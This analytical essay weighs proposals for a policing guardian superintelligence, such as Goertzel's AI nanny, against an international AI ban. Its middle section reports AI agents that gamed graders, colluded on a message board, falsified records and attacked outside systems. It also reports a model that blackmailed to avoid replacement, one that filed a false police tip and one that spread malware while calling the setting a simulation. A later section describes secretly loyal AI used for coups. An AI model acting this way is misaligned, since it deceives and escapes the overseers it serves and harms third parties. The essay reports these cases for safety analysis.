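The recent argument in Mindplex that only good superintelligence can stop bad superintelligence is much less specific. It calls for international cooperation and strong governance but does not describe the guardian's goals or say when its rule should end. Its examples of defensive technology are nuclear deterrence and antivirus software. Neither works like a singleton, since deterrence depends on rivals who can destroy each other and many companies sell antivirus software. Antivirus software also often misses new viruses until they have done some damage. The author also believes that creating superintelligent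 "mind children" is humanity's cosmic duty, and would therefore oppose a ban even if nobody needed protection.

| Version | Intelligence | Length of rule | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Far above human | No set limit | Individual freedom, except to harm others |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Far above human | Until humanity would want something else | What people would want on reflection |
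| Superintelligent singleton | Above human | Possibly permanent | Unspecified |
| AI nanny | As far above humans as humans are above apes | Up to 200 years, renewable | A fixed list of goals, limited by what a strong majority would oppose |
| Turchin's narrow AI | Above human only in some tasks | Unspecified | Those of the state that wins |
| Mindplex's "good" superintelligence | Above human at nearly everything | Unspecified | Those of "humanity", without a definition |

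### Goertzel's five premises

Goertzel gives the fullest argument for building such a system. It refers to a positive Singularity, by which he means a transition to vastly superhuman AI that turns out well for people. His premises are:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the rapid advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
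3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. An AI nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would very probably bring about a positive Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

He concludes that trying to build a nanny is probably a good idea.

#### Whether people can halt technology

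Supporters of a ban reject the opening premise, at least for AI. They do not need to halt all technology, and the draft treaty would not restrict most of it. Goertzel argues that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see a great opportunity. That is a good reason to doubt that one country can stop alone, but a much weaker reason to reject an agreement that includes China.

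Goertzel also relies on international cooperation. To the objection that an AI nanny would require a world government, he replies that one party could install it without asking anyone, or that the most powerful governments could cooperate once they understood the danger. But governments that could agree to put an AI in charge of the world could surely agree to inspect data centres. If they cannot agree even on inspections, the remaining route is for one party to seize power. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a recent interview with Shapira, Goertzel said that geopolitics did not seem to be moving towards a benevolent, democratic world government that could manage AI.

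#### Whether destruction is getting easier

Goertzel illustrates the growing danger by imagining a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training who work with terrorists. Aum Shinrikyo came fairly close to this in the 1990s but lacked competence, and AI could now supply some of it. The premise that the danger is growing is plausible as a forecast, but past attacks do not establish it.

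#### Whether people will lose the ability to monitor technology

Critics told Goertzel that worldwide surveillance would be too hard to build. He answered that surveillance technology was improving very fast, and cited David Brin's book *The Transparent Society*, which argues that everyone may soon be able to see what everyone else is doing. This answer weakens his premise, because people who can see everything are better able to monitor technology themselves.

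They would have far more recordings than they could ever watch, so they would need AI to sort them. He could cite this in reply, but it doesn't show that the AI should be in charge. His premise is more convincing when applied to monitoring AI itself. OpenAI failed to contain its own agents in July 2026, and most organisations have far less expertise.

#### Whether a nanny is easier to build

Goertzel's main technical argument is that a nanny would keep the same goals and roughly the same intelligence. A system that repeatedly redesigned itself would have to preserve its goals through every change, and its makers could not foresee what it would become. He calls building the nanny "merely" a very large and difficult engineering project, and in 2011 he thought people could do it in a couple of decades if they tried hard.

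A stable system is probably easier to build than one that keeps rebuilding itself, but it could still be too hard. According to the LessWrong reference article *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that making a nanny safe would require solving most of the same problems.

The difficulty of building an AI nanny also depends on the kind of AI. Goertzel expected the first advanced systems to have goals that their programmers wrote down explicitly, as in his own OpenCog project. He conceded that turning an AI into a nanny might be much harder if its designers did not understand how it represented the world. Today's frontier models are closer to this second case, since nobody can read their weights like a program. Goertzel told Shapira that he still sees language models as a component of a future AGI, not its centre. If he is right, programmers could write explicit goals into the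 rest of the system, but the leading companies have so far made most of their progress without such a design.

The time available has also shrunk. In the same interview, Goertzel predicted human-level AGI by about 2029 and a massive increase in capability six to 12 months later. A nanny's builders would have to install it worldwide in that interval, before a rival surpassed it. When critics asked how the nanny would stop someone from inventing a smarter machine, Goertzel compared it to a highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison works only if the people being supervised have no AI nearly as capable as the nanny, and the nanny must also hold back its own improvement.

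#### Whether long restrictions are undesirable

Goertzel acknowledges that his last premise is a value judgement. Someone who thinks humanity would be better off without vastly superhuman AI could accept his other premises and want the AI nanny to be permanent. People who share Goertzel's values have a reason to reject a permanent ban, but not a conditional one. The draft treaty might last for decades, while his nanny could delay superhuman AI for two centuries.

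He can say in the nanny's favour that people would live under it without disease or poverty. That would make a long restriction easier to bear, but only if the nanny works as intended.

Goertzel now argues in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that open, decentralised development is the safest path. He told Shapira that he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, partly because he expects his own team to finish first. He hopes that many superintelligences would then cooperate closely, since sharing ideas solves more problems than fighting does. Yudkowsky's deck-of-cards argument is the obvious objection to this hope.

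### Stopping a pathogen

Suppose five people decide to start a pandemic, and one of them has some training in biology. They want an AI model to supply the expertise they lack. A policing system would have several chances to stop them.

| Stage | What the system must see | What it must infer | What it could do | Who else could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Private conversations and messages | Whether the group is serious | Watch the members more closely | A judge who decides on a warrant |
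| Asking AI for help | Requests to models, including those on private computers | Whether the purpose is medicine or murder | Block the answer | Staff at the AI company |
| Buying supplies | Orders from every supplier in every country | Whether harmless-looking orders add up to a weapon | Hold the delivery | Suppliers, customs officers and police |
| Laboratory work | The inside of the room and the data from its machines | What the group is making | Cut the power, lock the doors, send robots | Police, if the work takes days or weeks |
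| Release | The group's movements | That an attack is about to begin | Physically stop the attackers | Only someone already nearby |

Most of the monitoring needed to police dangerous technology requires access to information rather than great intelligence. An AI company can already check requests to the models it runs, but not requests to an open-weight model on someone else's computer. A supplier can see its own orders but not its competitors'. If companies and governments shared their records, an ordinary program could match orders across suppliers.

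Combining different kinds of data also makes it easier to tell plotters from everyone else. Suppose the world has 100 such groups, with 500 members in all. A program that reads everyone's messages flags 99% of the plotters, but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other 8.2 billion people. It would flag 495 plotters and about 820,000 innocent people, so only about one suspect in 1,700 would be guilty. If a second program with the same error rates checked the suspects' purchases, and its mistakes were independent of the first program's, about 490 plotters and 82 innocent people would remain, few enough for police to investigate.

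In practice the two programs' mistakes would overlap. Both might flag an honest vaccine researcher, who writes about dangerous germs and also buys the equipment to grow them. Telling such researchers apart from plotters requires understanding what they are making. Human experts can often do this for familiar germs, but they might be unable to judge a new organism from its design alone. An AI much better than any biologist would help with that.

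Superintelligence would matter more if the plotters had a very capable AI of their own. Their AI could spread orders among many buyers, invent a convincing medical project as cover, and find a method unlike any known one. The watcher would then have to outthink another AI, and shared sales records might not be enough. An automated laboratory might also finish weeks of work in hours, leaving little time to get a warrant. If the group released the germ, a superintelligence might design a treatment within days, but factories would still have to make it and people would have to deliver it.

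Against less capable attackers, governments could get much of the same protection from record-sharing, screening by suppliers and AI that only advises the police. People would still authorise each search and arrest. A system that did everything itself would add the most at the release stage, or against attackers who worked at machine speed.

How much surveillance the system needs also depends on its power to intervene. The nanny could send robots and lock doors, but it would need to know in advance where to do so, which gives it a reason to read messages and listen to conversations. Yudkowsky's Sysop would have less need to judge people's intentions, because it would control matter so completely that it could make the final step of a dangerous plan fail. That control would also give it far more power over everything people did.

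### A ban with a different enforcer

If the five people wanted to train a dangerous AI instead, the system would look for chips, power use and training code in much the same way, and then shut down the computers. Goertzel's list requires this, because a rival AI could threaten the nanny's ability to achieve its goals. A singleton must by definition be able to prevent such threats. A policing superintelligence would therefore ban unauthorised superintelligence, with an exception for itself or its chosen successor.

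A superintelligence might enforce the ban much better than inspectors could. Satellites may miss a site with 10,000 chips, but a system with sensors in every building would have a good chance of finding 16 chips in a spare room. It could also keep watching for as long as it ran, whereas governments change and treaties lapse.

The two proposals therefore impose much the same rule on almost everyone, but with different enforcers. Governments would enforce the draft treaty, once they had an agreement and a way to track chips. Alignment researchers could then take decades over their work. A policing superintelligence couldn't protect anyone until it existed, so its builders would first have to solve alignment, or at least enough of it for a nanny. A reader of Goertzel's article pointed out that other people would be building their own AGI in the meantime. Nothing in his plan would stop them until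 the nanny was running.

Someone could support a ban first and a guardian superintelligence later. Scher and colleagues suggest that a halt might end with a single superintelligence project under global monitoring. That project could build the guardian. But nobody can pursue both at once, because the treaty would forbid work on a guardian, and its members could bomb the data centre where someone was building one.

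The order also affects whether a mistake can be corrected. Governments that wrote a bad treaty could amend it. Goertzel answered only "Oops" when critics asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw in the nanny just after its launch, when nobody could undo it.

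## Whether such a system could be made benevolent, and known to be

If nobody can undo the launch of a policing superintelligence, its makers have to state good aims, train the system to hold them, and confirm that it holds them before giving it power. Developers have failed at each of these steps with far weaker systems, and in 2026 some of the failures affected real people and organisations.

### Stating good aims

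In July 2026 Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police form for tips. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions prohibited risky actions such as logging in, buying things and giving out personal data, but not submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

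Any list of prohibitions has gaps, and a system that polices the world would meet far more situations than one that browses web pages. Goertzel's AI nanny has a broader rule that forbids actions a strong majority of people would oppose. That rule would probably have covered the false tip, but it can conflict with the nanny's other goals, such as helping to abolish disease. Suppose the nanny detects a new virus and can contain it only by closing every airport for a month, but a strong majority would oppose the closure because they don't believe in the danger. Goertzel does not say whether the rule or the goal takes priority.

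When critics asked how anyone could specify the AI nanny's goals precisely, Goertzel called it "a tough problem, without a perfect solution." He would instruct the nanny to be open to suggestions that it had misread its goals, but he admitted that it could misread that instruction too.

This part of the problem looks easier than it did in 2011. Language models understand ordinary moral language, so developers can describe the conduct they want in prose. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents that do this, and Anthropic's gives reasons for many of its rules to help Claude apply them to cases nobody foresaw. But a model can understand a rule without following it. Claude Haiku 4.5 could very probably have explained why nobody should send the police a made-up tip.

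### Training a system to hold them

Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by rewarding good results. The reward depends on what a grader can detect, so training may also reward a model for fooling the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025 in which a model trained on real coding tasks learned to cheat at them. Learning to cheat also led the model to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

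The largest known case of reward hacking outside a laboratory experiment involved OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of the ability to break into software. Each agent was meant to work alone. Faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and those agents looked for ways to cheat. They used a shared store of software packages to find other agents and set up a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

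Within hours, the agents worked out how the test generated its secret answers. But they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. So they tried to swap the target software for an easier version, alter their own records and tamper with the grader. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the grader worked.

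About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before it started, more than 90% joined, even though their written reasoning showed they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. A reader of the investigation's LessWrong page quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and refused, and the reader suggests honouring that agent by name.

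The investigation found that many of the tasks were impossible and that these agents were trying to fake a pass, whereas Kaplan described them as simply finishing their assigned task. A policing superintelligence with the same fault might hide the plots it had missed to protect its record. The agents had also begun to falsify evidence. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, they made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small, obvious trials aimed at the automated grader. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

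The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. In its own technical report, OpenAI calls reward hacking a common problem and says that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder persistence in the company's own models. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms, got around a fee to reach data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company says the cases had minimal real-world effects, and that in most of them Claude worked around a restriction when it should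 have stopped. This fault would be hard to train out of a policing system, because the system would need persistence to catch plotters who put obstacles in its way.

### Testing it before handing over power

Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The developers had told the models they had no internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

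Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes restarting the model from points in the middle of the incident and editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the same model, shown the evidence without the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. The company had said in July that its models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but in September it admitted that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements.

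The audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Testers had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

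How often a model misbehaves also depends on how much opportunity it has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with open internet access and no cyber safeguards, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts and found only seven runs, in four incidents, in which its models did something this serious, but in most of those transcripts the model had little chance to do such damage. A policing superintelligence would always have that chance, and nobody can test it by letting it run the world's robots and locks.

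Simulated trials can be misleading because models may behave differently when they think nothing is real. In a replica of the PyPI case, newer Claude models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result may overstate the danger. A trial could also understate the danger if a system with bad aims behaved well whenever it suspected a test.

Even perfectly realistic tests would give limited assurance. If a system passes all of n independent tests, its makers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one in a million, the system would have to pass three million tests in a row. If it made a billion decisions a day, it could still fail 1,000 times daily. The formula doesn't apply to a system that waits until it has power before acting on its real aims, because the tests would all take place before then.

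### Evidence that alignment is improving

None of the investigators found a model trying to take power for its own sake. In the four incidents Anthropic assessed, the models kept working on their assigned exercise and did not coordinate with other agents or conceal what they had done. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it carried on in most repeats. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

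Developers have also corrected specific faults. Mythos 5 was willing to do severe harm in about 80% of runs of the replica, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning has generally become less common across Anthropic's released models, and the company found that more alignment training reduced it. In the November 2025 experiment, the wider misbehaviour mostly did not develop when researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

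Anthropic's work on blackmail is perhaps the best example. In tests published in 2025, Claude threatened to reveal a fictional manager's secrets to avoid being replaced. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company attributes this to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on survival, and says newer models no longer do it. Finding a likely cause and removing the behaviour is real progress, but it did not prevent other failures. A follow-up on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes agents that altered records, hid a code change and coached a person acting on their behalf.

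Serious misconduct seems rare in ordinary use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in monitoring, fewer than one response in 10,000 got around a restriction and fewer than two in a million were clearly dishonest. The monitors found no long-running strategic deception. In 2025, Anthropic argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe.

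I think this evidence makes it hard to claim that present models are secretly hostile. It also suggests that an office assistant can be safe enough with good monitoring, because its mistakes are usually limited and people can switch it off. A guardian controlling the world's security would need to be much more reliable. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and warns that it might be the last.

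The behavior that optimists cite as evidence also differs from what they would need from a superintelligence. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should not undermine human oversight, so a well-behaved Claude lets people correct it. A superintelligent guardian would sometimes have to refuse human orders, because otherwise the first government that wanted a forbidden weapon could order it not to interfere. Its makers would have to train it to accept legitimate correction and resist attempts by anyone else to control it, and researchers have much less experience with that.

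### Whether a limited nanny is easier

Muehlhauser and Salamon object, according to LessWrong's summary, that making an AI nanny safe means solving "most, if not all" of the problems of a fully friendly superintelligence. The nanny has to understand human values well enough to tell protection from oppression, and its training has to give it those values and not just a desire for high scores. It must accept correction from the right people, give up power on schedule and behave the same way after the handover as before. Its makers also need some way to check all this.

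Goertzel replies that the nanny at least avoids the problem of keeping its goals intact through repeated redesign. He sees no reason why a system built to pursue certain goals would start replacing them, and he thinks the saying that power corrupts is true of human psychology, not of intelligent systems in general.

He is right that this removes a major source of failure. But none of the models in the 2026 incidents had redesigned itself. They misbehaved with the aims and habits that training had given them, so a limit on self-modification would not have helped. The nanny may be easier to build than a friendly superintelligence, but it may still be too hard to build safely.

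Goertzel also dismisses AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with almost any goal would seek resources and power. He considers the argument mainly evolutionary and thinks it applies only to systems competing with others of similar strength. The OpenAI agents are evidence against that. They were not fighting rivals for survival, yet they collected login credentials and gained administrator access to the package store because both were useful for their project. A nanny could likewise seek more control because more cameras and fewer locked doors would help it do its job.

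On balance, Muehlhauser and Salamon have the stronger argument. Goertzel's limits make the task smaller, but developers are now failing at the parts that remain. His plan also only postpones the part it omits, because the nanny must eventually hand over to a more intelligent AI, which somebody will have to make safe.

### Building the first one to stop the rest

Yudkowsky proposed building a friendly superintelligence first. Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, compares this to preventing nuclear arms by building the first bomb, connecting it to a global surveillance system and threatening anyone who tries to build another. He was less hostile to the AI nanny, which he took to be less than superintelligent.

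The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to his objection. The United States built it partly because scientists feared that Germany would get there first, but the German programme was nowhere near a bomb, and the Americans carried on after Germany surrendered. Their monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 with the help of information that spies had taken from the American project.

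Cortese concedes that a superintelligence might differ from an atomic monopoly, because it could gain control so quickly that whoever built it first would keep the advantage. That would make the plan more effective but also more dangerous, since a superintelligence, unlike a bomb, could have aims of its own, and its owners might be unable to take it apart.

Timing makes the danger worse, because the guardian's makers would have to build it while the threat from other projects was growing, probably in a race and by the same methods as those projects. More testing would help them find faults but would also give a rival time to finish. Muehlhauser and Helm warn that a self-improving AI could become so much more powerful than people that nobody could stop it from achieving its goals. A guardian would have this kind of power by design, so nobody could recall it if it were misaligned or if a small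 group had captured it.

Goertzel suggests observing how the nanny behaves before giving it too much power. It might begin by advising the police, then run security in one city, and later in one country. This would catch many careless mistakes. But at some point the system would become strong enough to resist correction, and its earlier behavior might be a poor guide to what it would do then.

#### When building first beats waiting

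Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Let a be the chance that a guardian built now would be catastrophically misaligned, and b the chance for one built after T more years of research. Let d be the yearly chance that something else, such as a rival's superintelligence or an engineered plague, causes a catastrophe in the meantime. If a well-made guardian would remove all other dangers, the total risk of waiting is

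1 − (1 − d)ᵀ × (1 − b),

and building now is safer only when a is lower than this. The numbers below are invented, and each case assumes a ten-year wait.

| Yearly danger while waiting (d) | Misalignment risk now (a) | Misalignment risk after ten years (b) | Total risk of waiting | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 5% | 14% | Wait |
| 5% | 30% | 5% | 43% | Build now |
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 43% | Wait |
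| 1% | 30% | 25% | 32% | Build now, narrowly |

If building the system carries a 30% risk now and a 5% risk later, building now and waiting are equally dangerous when the yearly danger during the wait is about 3%. An effective ban would lower that yearly danger, and productive research would lower the later risk, so either would strengthen the case for waiting. The argument for building a guardian first is therefore strongest for someone who expects a ban to fail and alignment research to stall, as long as the risk of building now isn't very high.

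This comparison leaves out the deaths from disease and old age that Bostrom counts. Including them would favour building sooner. The comparison also assumes that the guardian's makers finish first. If a careless rival beats them, their effort will have protected nobody and may have made the rival hurry.

The makers would also have to estimate the misalignment risk of their own system, and the team that underestimates it most is the likeliest to go ahead. Suppose the true risk is 60%, waiting carries a 43% risk, and five teams are able to build a guardian. If each has an independent one-in-five chance of wrongly putting its own risk at 30%, the chance that at least one of them decides to launch is

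1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%,

even though all five would be safer waiting.

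## Who would govern the watcher

Suppose one team gets lucky and builds a guardian that has the aims they chose and never deceives anyone. People could still object that the team had no right to choose those aims for everybody. A small group might also take control of the guardian, it might harm innocent people while looking for guilty ones, and people might never be able to replace it.

### Who sets its aims, and by what right

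A guardian's makers could write its aims themselves, as Goertzel would, or have it work out what humanity would want, as Yudkowsky proposed. They could also let it choose humanity's direction. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggests telling a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" once people are satisfied that it is fully aligned.

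All of these methods leave important choices to the builders. Under Yudkowsky's plan, programmers would still decide how to predict people's wishes and how much agreement is enough. Under Alexander's, somebody has to be satisfied that the AI is aligned, probably the company that trained it. Teslo asks how most of humanity would give its consent, and what democracy would mean afterwards. An employee of a leading AI company told her that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying.

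He argues that if careless developers are about to build a superintelligence, careful ones have no time to ask eight billion people for permission. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacks a plan of this kind that Alexander wants to keep as an option. Under the plan, the "good" AI companies would build dangerous AI as far ahead of everyone else as they could, work on its safety, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as a plan for one country to dominate the technology, because both assume that "we are the good guys," which any group can say about itself.

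Necessity sometimes justifies acting without consent. Firefighters can break down a door without asking the owner, but they leave when the fire is out, and the owner can sue them. By the same standard, an emergency might justify switching on a guardian, but not letting its makers keep control of it afterwards.

A worldwide vote would give the guardian better authority. Even if two-thirds of humanity agreed, about 2.7 billion people would live under a system they had not accepted, with no other country to move to. About 130 million people are born each year, so after 30 years nearly four billion more would never have had a say. National constitutions also bind people who never voted for them, but later generations can amend them. A vote could give the guardian lasting authority only if later votes could change it or switch it off.

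#### The November 2026 dispute

AI companies began arguing about such a handover in public in November 2026. On 25 November, Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), which reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also cited Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who had said in February that "in life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company slide from several years ago, which came out in a lawsuit, described a "utopia ruled by god in a box."

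Rival executives criticised the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have "the agency over the future." Castro (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea."

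Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too called handing government over to AI "a terrible idea." A follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), quotes his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products."

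Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Observers disagree about how much to believe him. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and doubts that the slide had full company approval. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) answers that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

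Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, thinks this amounts to no limits at all.

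None of these executives has endorsed a guardian, and all say they oppose a handover. But Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is hard to apply to policing, which can involve both. A guardian that stops someone from releasing a plague is performing a task, but it is governing if it decides which research is too dangerous or overrules an elected government that wants to allow that research. Amodei also wrote, in the post that Castro quotes, that no gain in efficiency or security justifies giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Taken literally, that rules out most versions of the guardian, because its whole justification is security.

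People could also end up with a guardian that nobody chose. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks people share this view because they believe the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Governments might automate border checks, then the screening of laboratory orders, then police dispatch, each for sensible reasons, until AI made most security decisions without any legislature having voted for that.

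### How a small group could capture it

Even if everyone agreed on a guardian's aims, somebody could later change them. Forethought researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied how a small group could use AI to seize power. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt this, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

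Until now, coups have needed a lot of helpers. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and his colleagues describe ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone. Each replacement might look like ordinary modernisation.
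- Someone with control over training could give a system a secret loyalty. The army and police would install it believing it was neutral, and it would behave normally until its real master needed it. If it helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
- Senior people in a company or government could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack. They could use these to gain more and more power until they were ready to stage a coup.

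The more people a plot needs, the less likely it is to stay secret. If each person who knows about it has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 1,000 people has a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of staying secret, or about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is about 95%.

A guardian would make all this easier. It would already do work that now takes police and soldiers, it would have to be stronger than any rival, and the public would have to take its loyalty largely on trust. A would-be dictator could gain the authority to instruct it instead of building up forces. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers so that no single developer can corrupt them all. That is good advice for an army, but it would not help against a guardian that can overpower every other system.

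The makers of a benevolent superintelligence could train it to refuse orders from usurpers. But it would then have to decide who was a usurper, and people sometimes disagree about that. In September 1993 Boris Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament, although the constitution gave him no power to do so. The Constitutional Court ruled against him, and parliament declared his vice-president the new president. Two weeks later the army sided with Yeltsin and shelled the parliament building. A superintelligence in the army's place would have decided who governed Russia by choosing which side to obey.

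A government can also capture the guardian slowly and legally, by amending its mandate. A mandate to stop "dangerous technology" might at first cover engineered germs. The government could then add encryption because plotters use it, and later the tools journalists use to protect their sources. A guardian working as designed would enforce every amendment.

### Innocent people

A guardian with good aims would still accuse innocent people, because plotters are so rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the world has 8 billion people and 1,000 of them are planning mass murder. The system detects 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It then raises

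0.99 × 1,000 = 990 true alarms and

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 ≈ 8,000,000 false ones.

Only about one alarm in 8,100 is true. The two numbers are equal when the false-alarm rate falls to

990 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000124%,

or one innocent person in about eight million. Even then, half the people the system accuses have done nothing.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Plotters flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
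|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 990 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 990 | 1 in 82 |
| 1 in 8.1 million | 990 | 990 | 1 in 2 |

These figures are for one round of screening. If the system screened everyone every day and its mistakes were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.1% a day would flag about 31% of innocent people within a year. In reality, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly. Microbiologists, farmers who buy fertiliser and novelists researching a thriller might remain under suspicion all their lives.

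The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after each one. If a police officer spends ten minutes on each, eight million alarms take about 170,000 working days, which the world's police could easily handle. If the system locks people up until it can rule out a threat, it confines eight million innocent people, compared with roughly 11 million in the world's prisons today.

A perfectly calibrated guardian might choose to lock them up anyway. Suppose each plotter has a 1% chance of killing a billion people, so that stopping one saves ten million lives on average. A flagged person has about a 1 in 8,100 chance of being a plotter, so each detention saves more than 1,200 lives on average. Even without malfunctioning, a system that only counted lives would detain all eight million, and would kill them if it had no other way to stop them. To prevent this, its makers would have to forbid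 some actions regardless of the expected benefit, and accept that the rule might one day let a plotter through.

People can also be slow to believe that a machine is wrong. Between 1999 and 2015 British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on an accounting system called Horizon, whose faults had made money appear to be missing. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise, and the accused could not get the records they needed to do so. Most waited until the 2020s for a court or Parliament to clear their names. Horizon was ordinary software that other programmers could examine. Someone accused by a superintelligence would have to contradict a system with a far better record than any human witness.

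### Why a regime could last

People can usually correct an unjust government in the end, if only because rulers die. A successor may change course, officials may turn against the leader, crowds may outnumber the police, or a foreign power may win a war. A government with a loyal superintelligence could prevent all of these. The system could enforce a founder's wishes long after the founder's death, because its weights do not age and can be copied. It would not desert the leader as officials might, and if it governed the whole world, there would be no foreign power to defeat it.

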